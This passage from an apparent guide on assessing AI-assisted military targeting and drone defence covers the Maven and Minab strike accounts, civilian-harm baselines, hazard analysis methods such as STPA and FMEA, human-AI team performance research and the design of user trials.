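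AI's part in the strike is much less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that human error probably had. The newspaper reported that Anthropic's language model, Claude, works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets.

Bloomberg later published a different account from people involved in the internal review, and EconoTimes summarised that account in October. Military records still labelled the school site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and the system had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly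 to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Leaving a school in the records as a military site and accepting a recommendation without checking it are both human errors. Maven may still have made both more dangerous by putting an old record on a strike list faster than staff could question it. To tell, outsiders would need to know whether the site would have been on the list without Maven, who examined the record and for how long, and whether they had a recent image of the building. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't show how much Maven influenced the decision.

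Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help a great deal if the software compares records with recent images, but it will confirm the same mistake if it uses the same outdated database.

The witnesses who warned Congress on 16 September about the speed of AI targeting also said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio reports that the critics' concern extends beyond weapons that select and engage targets, so it would also cover decision-support systems such as Maven. Their testimony can't establish what happened in Minab. But an assessor can test the concern before deployment by planting outdated records in an exercise and counting how many the operators find in the time they have.

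### Assessing people the team cannot consult

The Ministry of Defence tells forces to engage with communities about their protection needs "where feasible", and to work with host nations, humanitarian organisations, academics and others. It says planners will need to pay for extra liaison posts. When a team can't speak to the people themselves, it can combine several kinds of indirect evidence.

| Source | What it can supply | Main weakness |
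|---|---|---|
| People who know the group, such as a head teacher or ambulance planner | Daily routines and likely problems | They may not share the group's risks or opinions |
| Humanitarian organisations | Where people shelter, which services they need, and what has harmed them before | They have to remain neutral and may refuse to help |
| Records of past harm | The kinds of incident that occur and how often | They miss harm that nobody reported or accepted |
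| Population data | How many people are present, by age and sex | They go out of date, especially when people flee |

Humanitarian organisations often know the most about civilians, but asking them for help can endanger them. If a charity helps to adjust a targeting system, an enemy may treat its staff as part of the attacking force. The ministry tells forces to avoid militarising aid. It is safer to ask such an organisation for the locations of schools and clinics that need protection than for its opinion of a weapon.

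Population data should record time as well as place. A school may be empty at midnight and hold hundreds of children at ten in the morning, a difference that a district average would hide. The ministry asks for data broken down by sex and age, which would also show where children are concentrated. For the air base, the team needs to know who is outdoors under the line of fire at different hours, and whether that changes during school holidays or on market days.

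The sources will sometimes disagree. A head teacher may want a loud public alarm for every alert, while a doctor worries that the alarms will keep patients awake. The team should record both views, because averaging them would hide the disagreement from the approver.

### Collateral damage models

Armed forces use collateral damage models to estimate how much unintended harm an attack on a lawful target would do to civilians and their property. The basic inputs are the weapon, the place, the time, the available shelter and the number of people nearby. A very simple model multiplies the number of civilians within range by each person's chance of injury.

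Suppose that each time the air base fires its gun, debris falls on a street where 20 people are outdoors by day and two at night, and each person has a one in 200 chance of injury. With these illustrative numbers, the model predicts an average of 0.1 injuries per firing by day, ten times the 0.01 it predicts at night.

Models of this kind usually assume that the target is what the force thinks it is. If a database labels a school as a barracks, the model counts the neighbours but leaves out the children inside. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 civilian casualties around a building, but there is a 2% chance that the building is really a school where the attack would injure or kill 100 people. The expected number is then 0.5 + (0.02 × 100) = 2.5, five times the model's figure. With a 4% chance, it is 4.5. An assessor should ask for the chance of misidentification as a separate input, and check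 how much the result changes when that chance is higher than expected.

Maathuis and Cools propose a model for estimating harm from attacks on an enemy's AI systems. It doesn't cover strikes that AI recommends, although the paper's title suggests it does. An enemy's AI system may share data infrastructure with a hospital, so malware aimed at the system could also interrupt medical services. They demonstrate the model on a hypothetical attack of this kind.

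The model describes the expected harm by how long it lasts, how far it spreads, and what form it takes, from disrupted services to physical destruction. It also uses ratings for severity and likelihood, and rules that combine the inputs. One rule calls for measures to reduce the harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe". Reviewers can trace which ratings triggered the rule, which is an advantage over an unexplained score. However, the threshold is hard to defend because a 70% chance of severe harm to civilians would not trigger the rule.

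The questions about duration and spread are still useful for other systems. If the air base added a jammer to its drone defences, the team would need to know how long people in the town might lose phone or navigation signals, and over what area. A model that only counted injuries from debris would not include these disruptions.

### When nobody has recorded civilian harm

A state that doesn't record the civilians it harms has no baseline for judging how a new system changes that harm. In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the UK Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans autonomous targeting.

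The Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable when AI supplements or replaces an existing method. If they are, the team may be able to justify the new system by showing that it is at least equivalent overall. But a team can't show that a targeting aid is at least as safe for civilians as the old method if nobody knows how many civilians the old method harmed.

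The Ministry of Defence says in its human security policy that protecting civilians is integral to all military operations. It also says that forces should report the wider impact of operations on children. But it makes these aims subject to the circumstances of each operation, including the resources available. Its summary of how it assesses the policy focuses on whether forces take human security into account, how effective this is, and whether it supports defence objectives. A force could do well on those measures without counting everyone it had harmed.

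Even where records exist, they may leave out disputed cases. The US military rejected Barakat's claim about the Barisha attack, and Shabibi reports that the results of a second review were never released. If a force records only the harm it accepts, its old methods will look safer than they were. A new system with better record-keeping could then appear more dangerous only because more of the harm it causes is recorded.

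The lack of a baseline weakens both the argument that AI reduces civilian harm and the argument that it increases it. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair challenge to claims that it reduces civilian deaths. But a rise in deaths after the military introduced AI wouldn't show that AI caused it, because deaths also rise when fighting intensifies.

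The air base can create its own baseline with fairly little effort. For several months before the AI aid arrives, staff can log each road closure, delayed ambulance and shot fired, and give townspeople a way to report harm. The ministry already requires clearly signposted ways to seek redress where AI may affect people's wellbeing, and complaints made that way could add to the record.

Strikes abroad are much harder to assess. A force can give analysts past cases whose outcomes are known and compare their decisions with and without the aid. It can also check its records against those of outside monitors of civilian harm, such as Airwars. Neither method will reveal deaths that nobody noticed. Where evidence is missing, the team should write "unknown", because an approver who reads "no recorded civilian harm" may assume there was none.

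## Analysing how people and the system can fail together

An air base can work out much of what might go wrong with its drone aid before buying it. Analysts write down the operator's job step by step, decide which parts the aid will do in each mode, and look for combinations of human and machine behaviour that could hurt somebody. This desk work costs far less than a trial, and testers can use it to choose which situations to stage.

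### Breaking the job into tasks

A task analysis divides a job into steps and records what information each step needs, how long it takes and what could go wrong. In the mode where the aid fires only with approval, the operator's steps might be:

1. notice the alert and find the object on the screen
2. look for the object on the list of known flights
3. turn the camera towards it
4. decide whether it is hostile
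5. approve or reject fire
6. tell the commander and log the decision.

Writing out the steps can expose problems that an accuracy figure would not. For example, the flight list may be on a different screen, behind the operator. When alerts come quickly, the operator may still be logging one object when the next appears.

British teams do this work under the Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration in defence systems (JSP 912)* (2014), a policy on identifying and trading off the considerations about people that could affect new equipment. The ministry updated it in May 2024, but according to JSP 936, the policy and its supporting standard and guides do not specifically address AI. This is a practical problem for the analyst because retraining an AI aid can make the task analysis outdated even if the screen looks the same. For example, the aid might start flagging gliders, which would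 change the operator's job. With an ordinary radar display, the analysis stays valid until someone changes the equipment or the procedure.

A task analysis also tends to describe the job as the designers imagine it. An operator who has rejected 30 false alerts in a row may stop opening the flight list, a shortcut that won't be in any manual. Analysts can find some of these shortcuts by watching the people who guard the base now, but they can't observe habits that operators will form with the new system until it is in use.

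### Dividing the work in every mode

Once the team has written down the tasks, it decides who or what does each one. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (paragraph 125) requires an analysis of this function allocation across all modes and levels of autonomy. The analysis must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. It must also explain what people contribute to safety, performance, resilience and the prevention of bias, and how the design supports those contributions.

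For the drone aid, a first version might look like this.

| Task | Advise | Act on approval | Act unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the object | Aid | Aid | Aid |
| Judge whether it is hostile | Operator, after an alert | Operator, after an alert | Aid, unless the operator disagrees in time |
| Aim the gun | Gun crew | Aid | Aid |
| Start firing | Gun crew, on the commander's order | Aid, once the operator approves | Aid, when the countdown ends |
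| Prevent a wrong shot | Operator, commander and gun crew | Operator | Operator, within the countdown |

The bottom row shows that fewer people are involved as the aid does more. In the advise mode, three people have a chance to notice that the object is a light aircraft. In the other two modes, only one person does, and in the last mode that person has limited time.

Assigning a task to a person does not establish that they can do it. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* draws on NATO research that breaks human control into six dimensions. The person needs a real choice of actions, the ability to change what the system does, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict how it will behave. Each is a matter of degree. For example, an operator with a "stop" button and eight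 seconds to use it can change what the system does but may not have enough time. The paper uses the term "nominal human control" for cases where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no real influence.

The NATO group turned the six dimensions into sample requirements for designers. One requires the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The square brackets mark a blank that each project fills with a measurable figure and a test. This is sensible, but choosing the figure and test is the hardest part, and Boardman and McNeish say the methods need significant further work.

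They also point out that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible, for example when a weapon defends a small area against a fast attack. People then have to control the system beforehand, by limiting where, when and at what it may fire. If the air base uses the act-unless-stopped mode, its table needs an extra row for those limits, with the name of the officer who sets them.

The assessment also needs a column for breakdowns. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (European Defence Agency, 2025) includes a case study of a fictional operator who flies an armed drone towards enemy vehicles. The drone's AI can finish the attack if jamming cuts the radio link, but it can't tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones, so she must be certain that the autonomous mode is off before flying over her own side. Later she switches it on and confirms a target, but the video cuts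 out several hundred metres before the drone reaches it. She can then no longer see what the drone is doing or call it back. A teammate watching through another aircraft tells her that it hit the right vehicle.

The working group lists effects on the task, the individual, the team, the organisation and its regulators. It lists workload as both a benefit and a harm. The AI reduces the operator's workload by taking over a difficult final approach, but when the link fails she has to work out what is happening without feedback, and her questions distract other teams. A function allocation that covered only the working link would leave out this harm. At the air base, the equivalent question is what the gun does if the operator's console loses its connection during the countdown.

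### Tracing a harm back to its causes

Function allocation sets out who should do what, and hazard analysis looks for ways that arrangement could lead to harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, suits this purpose because it treats commanders, operators and software as controllers. Each controller gives commands, receives feedback and acts on some picture of what is going on. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method in four steps.

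The team begins with losses, which are outcomes that anyone with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. For the drone aid, these include deaths on the base in an attack, deaths in the town or the air from the base's own fire, and the death of a patient whose ambulance is stopped by a road closure. The team then names the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For example, "the gun fires at a harmless object" is a hazard, and "the operator is distracted" is one possible cause of it. A team that writes down causes this early tends to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards.

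The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The commander chooses the mode, the operator approves or stops fire and closes the road, and the aid aims the gun. Information flows back up the same chain. The diagram alone may reveal a gap. For example, the commander might get a weekly count of drones stopped but hear nothing about false alerts or the road, and so lack information that might lead them to choose a safer mode.

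In the third step, the analysts take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas identify four ways.

| What goes wrong with the command | Example at the air base |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The operator doesn't approve fire while a hostile drone approaches |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong situation | The operator approves fire at a light aircraft |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The operator approves fire when the drone is already over the town, and debris falls on houses |
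| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The operator keeps the road closed after the danger has passed |

Each entry describes the real situation, not what the operator believed. The analysts repeat the exercise for every mode, because an operator who does nothing may let a hostile drone through in one mode and let the gun shoot down a visiting pilot in another.

The last step is to ask why each unsafe command might occur. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists common causes for human operators: missing, late or unclear feedback; a mistaken idea of how the system behaves; and faulty procedures or instructions. An operator might approve fire at a light aircraft because its flight plan never reached the list. Or the operator might think the aid had already checked the list, or be following a standing order to approve every alert at night. These causes need different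 remedies, so recording only "operator error" would not show which remedy is needed. The analysts also look for correct commands that fail on the way, such as a "stop" that reaches the gun after it has fired.

Each cause then becomes a testable requirement. For example, one might be that the aid must not offer the "approve" button unless the flight list is less than a minute old.

The US Missile Defense Agency has used a version of this method on its own defences. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) demonstrates it on a fictional interceptor system. The paper examines a "fire enable" command, which allows a launch station to accept launch orders. The software is supposed to send this command only if an operator has declared weapons free and the system is tracking at least one active object. But the operators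 choose the rules for when an object stops counting as active. If they switch off all the rules, old objects remain active indefinitely, and an accidental weapons-free command would enable firing with no threat in the sky, even though every component works as its designers intended.

Pereira and colleagues value the method partly because the analysis is complete once somebody has examined every command. But it is complete only for the losses on the list. In their worksheet, they dismiss a missing fire-enable command because it can't cause an accidental launch. At the air base, people could die if a gun doesn't fire during an attack, so the team has to analyse the missing command too.

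According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), STPA has also traditionally relied on agreement about what is unsafe. The base commander and the ambulance service would agree that a crashing aircraft is unsafe, but they may disagree about a ten-minute road closure. When several people share control, analysts also need to examine gaps in coordination between them. For example, two operators at the air base could each assume that the other had checked the camera. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* describes an extended version of STPA that researchers applied to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment's multi-drone missions. Observers of those missions had seen unclear roles, poor communication, and human operators and autonomous drones working towards different goals.

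### Looking for broken parts

Failure modes and effects analysis is much older, with military uses going back to the 1940s. The analyst lists the components, the ways each can fail, and the effects of each failure. For the drone aid, the radar might lose power, the camera lens might fog, or the road barrier might stick. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse reasonable failure modes and design against them where possible. It also tells them to consider failures that spread between connected systems, which are hard to capture in a list of separate parts.

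It handles people poorly too, because an operator who believes a wrong alert hasn't broken down the way a radar does. Leveson and Thomas give an example in which no component failed. During a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software selected a live missile with a clearer path instead.

In one of the two accidents involving the Patriot air defence system in 2003, the system classified a British Tornado returning from Iraq as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer an electronic identification check, and the American crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. An analysis of individual parts could have covered the aircraft's identification equipment, which British investigators presumed to be faulty. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly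 Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) also examined the interactions between the crew, the equipment and the command structure, using an accident analysis method based on the same theory as STPA. McCarthy argues that conventional inquiries often stop once they find an operator to blame, but the British inquiry also examined missile classification, the rules of engagement, training and aircraft routes. The interactions McCarthy describes are also easier to find after an accident than before one.

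Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed STPA, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. The air base can use both kinds of method, with failure mode analysis for the radar, gun and barrier, and STPA for how this equipment and the people interact.

### Putting a probability on human error

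STPA is a worst-case method and, by design, does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It might show that an operator could approve fire at a light aircraft, but the people running the base also need to know whether to expect this once a decade or once a week.

Analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate that number. The methods vary so much that Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, commissioned the *Review of human reliability assessment methods* to decide which were acceptable in risk assessments. Some rely on published tables, such as the human error assessment and reduction technique (HEART), which gives a basic failure probability for each type of task. The analyst then raises it for conditions such as time pressure. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing from an oil and gas industry group, gives the example of a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension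 and skill and has a failure probability of 0.16. Time pressure can multiply that by up to 11, which gives 1.76. Since no probability can exceed 1, the analyst treats failure as certain.

That result is a useful warning that the job may be impossible in the time available, but it is not a credible forecast that every hurried operator will misjudge every alert. A single failure probability also combines two errors with very different consequences, approving a shot at a bird and rejecting a shot at a hostile drone. The tables can't show how an operator's judgement changes after a month with this aid. HPOG describes another technique with more detailed tables for errors such as selecting the wrong control on a panel. Those figures may help to design the console, but they don't cover misplaced trust in an alert.

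### Calculating the joint result

The base can get a more useful estimate by combining the aid's errors with the operators' responses. Take the illustrative month's 19 true alerts and roughly 39 false ones. Suppose the aid is in the approval mode, and operators approve 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. The base then fires at:

- 19 × 0.95 = about 18 hostile drones
- 39 × 0.10 = about 4 harmless objects.

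Now suppose a shorter shift handover or a run of attacks makes operators rush more, and they approve 25% of the false alerts. The base still fires at about 18 hostile drones, but also at about 10 harmless objects. The supplier's accuracy report would be the same in both cases because the software hasn't changed.

| Operators' response | Hostile drones fired at, out of 20 | Harmless objects fired at, out of 980 | Share of targets that are harmless |
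|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 95% of true and 10% of false alerts | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| Approve 95% of true and 25% of false alerts | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| Approve every alert | 19 | 39 | 67% |

The last row also describes the act-unless-stopped mode when the operator never stops anything. In that case, the system engages one more hostile drone a month than it would with a careful operator, and fires about 35 more shots at harmless objects.

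The same arithmetic shows how a better aid could make things worse. Suppose engineers halve the false alerts to about 20 a month, but the improvement makes operators less careful and they approve 25% of those that remain. The base would then fire at about five harmless objects a month, one more than with the worse aid and more careful operators.

These approval rates are invented, and the base would need trials with its own operators to replace them. Even a measured average can be misleading, because the aid and the operators may make mistakes about the same objects. Hobby drones look like hostile ones on camera, while birds usually don't. Suppose eight of the 39 false alerts are hobby drones, and operators approve half of those but reject all the others. The result is still four wrong shots, an average of about 10%. If a flying club's open day then adds ten more hobby-drone alerts, the base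 would predict one extra wrong shot from the average, but it should expect five. The team should therefore do the calculation separately for each common kind of object.

### What experiments show about combined performance

Research on how well people work with AI offers a rough check on such estimates. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Berger and colleagues later re-examined, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than the people alone, but when the AI alone was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI.

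One experiment produced both outcomes with the same set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the base has a reason to preserve its operators' own skill at recognising drones.

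Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative systems in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern is much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The older analysis may be a closer match for the air base, since software that sorts radar tracks is not generative AI.

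*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found, more encouragingly, that working with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, raised people's scores by 16 percentage points on average, and that the stronger GPT-4o raised them by 24. People using GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't simply copying its answers. However, people can question a language model and ask it to clarify, which they can't do with the drone aid's red box.

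None of these averages can show whether operators improve the drone aid, partly because the answer depends on how the base counts mistakes. With the careful operators in the table, the aid and operators together make about six mistakes a month, missing two hostile drones and firing at four harmless objects. The aid alone, firing on every alert, would make about 40. The combination looks far better by total mistakes, but a commander who cared only about stopping drones would prefer the aid alone, because it stops one more a month.

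The research hints that dividing the task between people and AI could improve performance. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in the approval mode. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few for a firm result. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better performance, though they caution that this doesn't establish cause. The air base could try it by having the aid remove every object that matches a known flight, so that operators spend their time on the rest. The team would then have to repeat the hazard analysis, because a hostile drone that the aid mistook for a listed flight would never appear on the operator's screen.

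## Testing with users before deployment

The operators' approval rates in the desk analysis were guesses. A trial with the air base's own operators can replace those guesses with measurements, provided the people, the workload and the aid's mistakes resemble what the base will have once the aid is in use.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) gives American test teams official guidance on this. It lists 13 concepts that affect how well people can use an AI system and pairs each with an action for the test plan. Six of them are easy to apply to the drone aid.

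| Concept | What testers should do | At the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Mental models | Check whether operators can predict what the system will do | Ask what the gun does if nobody touches the console |
| Boundary awareness | Find out what operators know about the system's limits | Ask which types of drone the engineers never tried |
| Workload | Measure normal and abnormal workload, within safety limits | Test a quiet night shift and a minute with a dozen alerts |
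| Trust and reliance | Compare operators' trust with the system's performance in different conditions | Compare approvals in clear weather and in fog |
| Emergence (unexpected behaviour) | Pay for free play and follow up any surprises | Let a visiting team fly drones however it likes |
| Training quality | Test the training on typical users | Use the ordinary night shift |

The department acknowledges that no ready-made measures exist for emergence or for how well a system explains itself. It also left generative AI to a later edition, so a team testing a language model will have to work out more for itself.

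### Designing the trial

The guidebook warns against judging training by how engineers, contractors or "golden" crews perform. Golden crews are teams of unusually good operators that suppliers like to bring to demonstrations. The air base should instead choose people from its normal rota, including recent arrivals and people about to finish a week of night shifts. Testers should keep the results of people who struggled, because the base will have such people on duty.

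A realistic workload is harder to arrange because the aid raises only about one alert per shift. Testers who want a lot of data in one afternoon will be tempted to show an alert every minute. This tests whether operators can judge an alert, but not whether they notice one after six hours without any. The base needs some sessions with frequent alerts and some with alerts as rare as on a normal shift, and operators should have their usual telephone calls and paperwork in both.

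The trial also needs to include mistakes by the aid at known points, so that testers can count how often operators catch them. These should include, at least, alerts for harmless objects and hostile drones that raise no alert. The best source is recordings on which the real aid went wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that about a third of the studies it examined used a simulated AI. Scripting a simulated aid's mistakes gives testers more control, but invented mistakes may be more obvious than real ones, because a real false alert is probably triggered by something that looks like a drone.

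The number of planted mistakes matters too. Only about one in three alerts at the base is correct. If most alerts in the trial are correct, operators will learn to approve them, so some sessions should keep the real proportions. Other sessions can include many more silent misses than the one a month expected in service, because testers would otherwise wait weeks for each one. Testers should report the two sets of results separately.

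To measure the aid's effect, each operator works with it and without it, on different recordings of similar difficulty. Half start with the aid and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Kahn and colleagues first gave their West Point cadets five practice rounds with feedback, to make sure they understood the task. When working without the aid, operators must have their normal equipment and procedures, because otherwise the comparison would exaggerate the aid's benefit.

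Every mode needs its own test. For the act-unless-stopped mode, testers use a simulated gun and count how often operators stop a wrong shot before the countdown ends. They should also change the mode between shifts and see whether the next operator notices. The tests should include degraded conditions, such as fog on the camera, an outdated flight list or a jammed link. Three modes, four sets of conditions and two crew sizes already make 24 combinations, which is too many to test thoroughly. Testers can use the hazard analysis to choose the combinations most likely to hurt somebody.

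### Research ethics approval

A user trial is an experiment on people. Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own ethics committee for research with human participants, and American institutions use review boards.

An ethics committee will want to know whether operators can refuse to take part without consequences, which is easier if the person asking is not their commander. It will also ask who sees the scores. Operators who expect their promotion board to hear about a missed drone will behave more cautiously in the trial than on normal duty, so keeping scores confidential protects the results as well as the volunteers. If the scenarios include shooting down a friendly pilot, the team should plan for how to support distressed participants.

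Testing with planted mistakes can involve deceiving users. A British and American trial with military medics went further and concealed the AI altogether. The medics reviewed decisions by a lead "medic" whose way of deciding matched or clashed with their own, then chose whether to delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI, according to Dstl (2026). Pathfinder International reports that the trial took place in October 2025 at sites including RAF Brize Norton, as part of an American research programme. The trial concealed the AI because medics who knew about it might have reacted to the idea of AI rather than to the decisions.

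The air base needs much less. The consent form can say that the aid makes mistakes, without saying when, and the testers can explain the details afterwards. The warning shouldn't spoil the experiment, because operators in service ought to know that most alerts are false.

Tests with users need safety clearance as well as research approval. The Department of Defense requires safety documents before service personnel use a system in operational tests, and expects evidence that the personnel can recognise unintended behaviour and stop it promptly.

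### Choosing a setting

No single setting can provide everything the assessment needs.

| Setting | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Every operator sees the same events, and wrong shots hurt nobody | Artificial data, and no real danger |
| Wargame | A human opponent adapts, and commanders have to make choices | Few repetitions, each one different |
| Field exercise | Real sensors, weather and communications | Expensive, with few events and strict safety limits |
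| Limited release | Real shifts and real neighbours | Mistakes can cause harm, and attacks are rare |

Simulation is the natural first step, but the Department of Defense considers current simulations not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions. It also expects simulators that it approved for conventional systems to need new approval for AI. An aid trained on real radar signals may react oddly to simulated ones, such as the signal from a computer-generated gull. Replaying recordings of real signals avoids part of this problem.

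Tests in a simulator must include real operators. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates both the human and the AI in a team that plans an attack. Its model represents the human operator as a set of numbers, with expertise starting at 0.50 and trust at 0.40. When the surroundings are uncertain enough, trust falls sharply and the AI rapidly loses authority. Such a simulation can suggest questions to test, such as whether operators abandon the aid after a night of poor results. It can't answer them, because its results follow from equations that the researchers chose.

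A wargame adds an opponent. At the air base, officers playing the attackers might send a dozen cheap hobby drones to tire the operators before the main attack. A recording from a quiet month would not include that tactic. The result depends a lot on who plays, so a single game is better for finding a weakness than for measuring how common it is.

Field exercises test the system with the rest of the organisation. The American army took COA-GPT, an AI tool that helps generate plans, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. An exercise is also the first chance to measure effects on the town. The base could warn residents, close the road for ten minutes and ask the ambulance service to time the diversion.

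In a limited release, the base can first run the aid without showing its alerts to anyone, then compare them with what the guards did. This shows how the aid performs on the local birds and aircraft, but not how people respond to it. The base might then let guards see the aid's advice on a few shifts, with both firing modes locked. The Department of Defense recommends releasing AI systems in phases to reduce risk, by limiting either the functions or the users.

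### Measuring workload and awareness

The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers average the six ratings, either equally or weighted by how much the operator says each one mattered. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), an experiment on how people use an AI's advice in complex tasks, used the same six scales.

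No workload score marks the point at which a job becomes unsafe, so comparing scores with and without the aid matters more than the score alone. The separate ratings are often more useful than their average, which might not change if the aid lowers mental demand but raises time pressure. Testers should also collect ratings soon after each busy period, because an operator who fills in the form at the end of a shift will blend short busy periods with hours of quiet.

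For awareness, testers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator about the situation at that moment. The questions cover three levels: what is there, what it means, and what will happen next. For the drone aid they might include:

- How many objects are within two kilometres of the runway?
- Which of them is on the flight list?
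- Which mode is the aid in?
- Where will the nearest object be in one minute?

The testers then compare the answers with the simulation's record. This is much stronger evidence than asking operators whether they felt aware, since people who have missed something don't know they missed it. Testers can't pause a live exercise or a real drone, but in the field an observer can ask one question at a time and record how long the answer takes. The Department of Defense wants measures of awareness that go beyond self-report, but advises teams not to commit to them without adequate resources. Teams need people to write the questions, program the pauses and mark the answers.

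### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of how people use a system's advice is the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which the operator's final decision matches the system's. It can mislead, because an operator who approves all 58 alerts scores 100% even though about 39 of those decisions are wrong. The switch fraction, or how often people drop their own answer for the system's, has the same problem unless testers also record who was right.

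Better measures separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. The first is how often people who were initially wrong switched their answer when the AI was right. The second is how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Both require the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice. The base's operators never do this, because the alert is what draws their attention to the object. For them, the practical measures are the share of true alerts approved, the share of false alerts approved, and the number of hostile drones missed when no alert came.

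Testers should record the decisions users make rather than their opinions about those decisions. Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre placed participants in realistic simulations because earlier work on AI and moral choices had relied on surveys.

Signal detection theory combines the two approval rates into a measure of how well operators tell hostile drones from harmless objects. It assumes that every alert gives the operator an impression of how hostile the object is. Impressions of real drones form one bell curve, and impressions of harmless objects form another, lower on the scale and partly overlapping. The operator approves fire whenever the impression passes some threshold. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′:

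d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true alerts that the operator approves, and F is the share of false alerts that the operator approves. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. A d′ of zero means the operator can't tell true alerts from false ones.

With the illustrative approval rates of 95% and 10%, d′ is 1.64 − (−1.28), or about 2.9. If rushed operators have approval rates of 95% and 25%, d′ falls to 1.64 − (−0.67), or about 2.3.

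The fall in d′ shows that rushed operators had become worse at telling the objects apart, not just readier to fire. If they had only lowered their threshold, d′ would have stayed the same and they would have approved about 99% of the true alerts, but they still approved only 95%. An instruction to be more careful would reduce the wrong shots but also lead operators to reject more real drones. More time or a better camera view would help them tell the objects apart.

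Assessors can use the same formula to check whether operators improve on the aid. Across all 1,000 objects in the month, the aid alone flags 95% of hostile drones and 4% of the rest, for a d′ of about 3.4. With careful operators, the base fires at about 90% of hostile drones and 0.4% of the rest, and d′ rises to 3.9. With rushed operators it is 3.6, still better than the aid alone. However, d′ does not reflect how serious each mistake is. It also depends on the bell curves being a fair description, and it has no finite value for an operator who approves everything. Assessors should therefore report the two approval rates alongside d′.

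### How much a trial can prove

Suppose operators face 60 false alerts in a trial and reject every one. It would be a mistake to conclude that they never approve a false alert. If their true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers find the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 4.9%.

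Even after a trial with no wrong shots, the true rate of firing on false alerts could be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. With 39 false alerts a month, that would be nearly two wrong shots a month.

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 trials without an error, or about 4,740 trials if one error occurs. The base would need more than six years to collect 2,995 false alerts in service. Presenting them in a simulator at one a minute would take about 50 hours, but the work would be quite unlike the real job.

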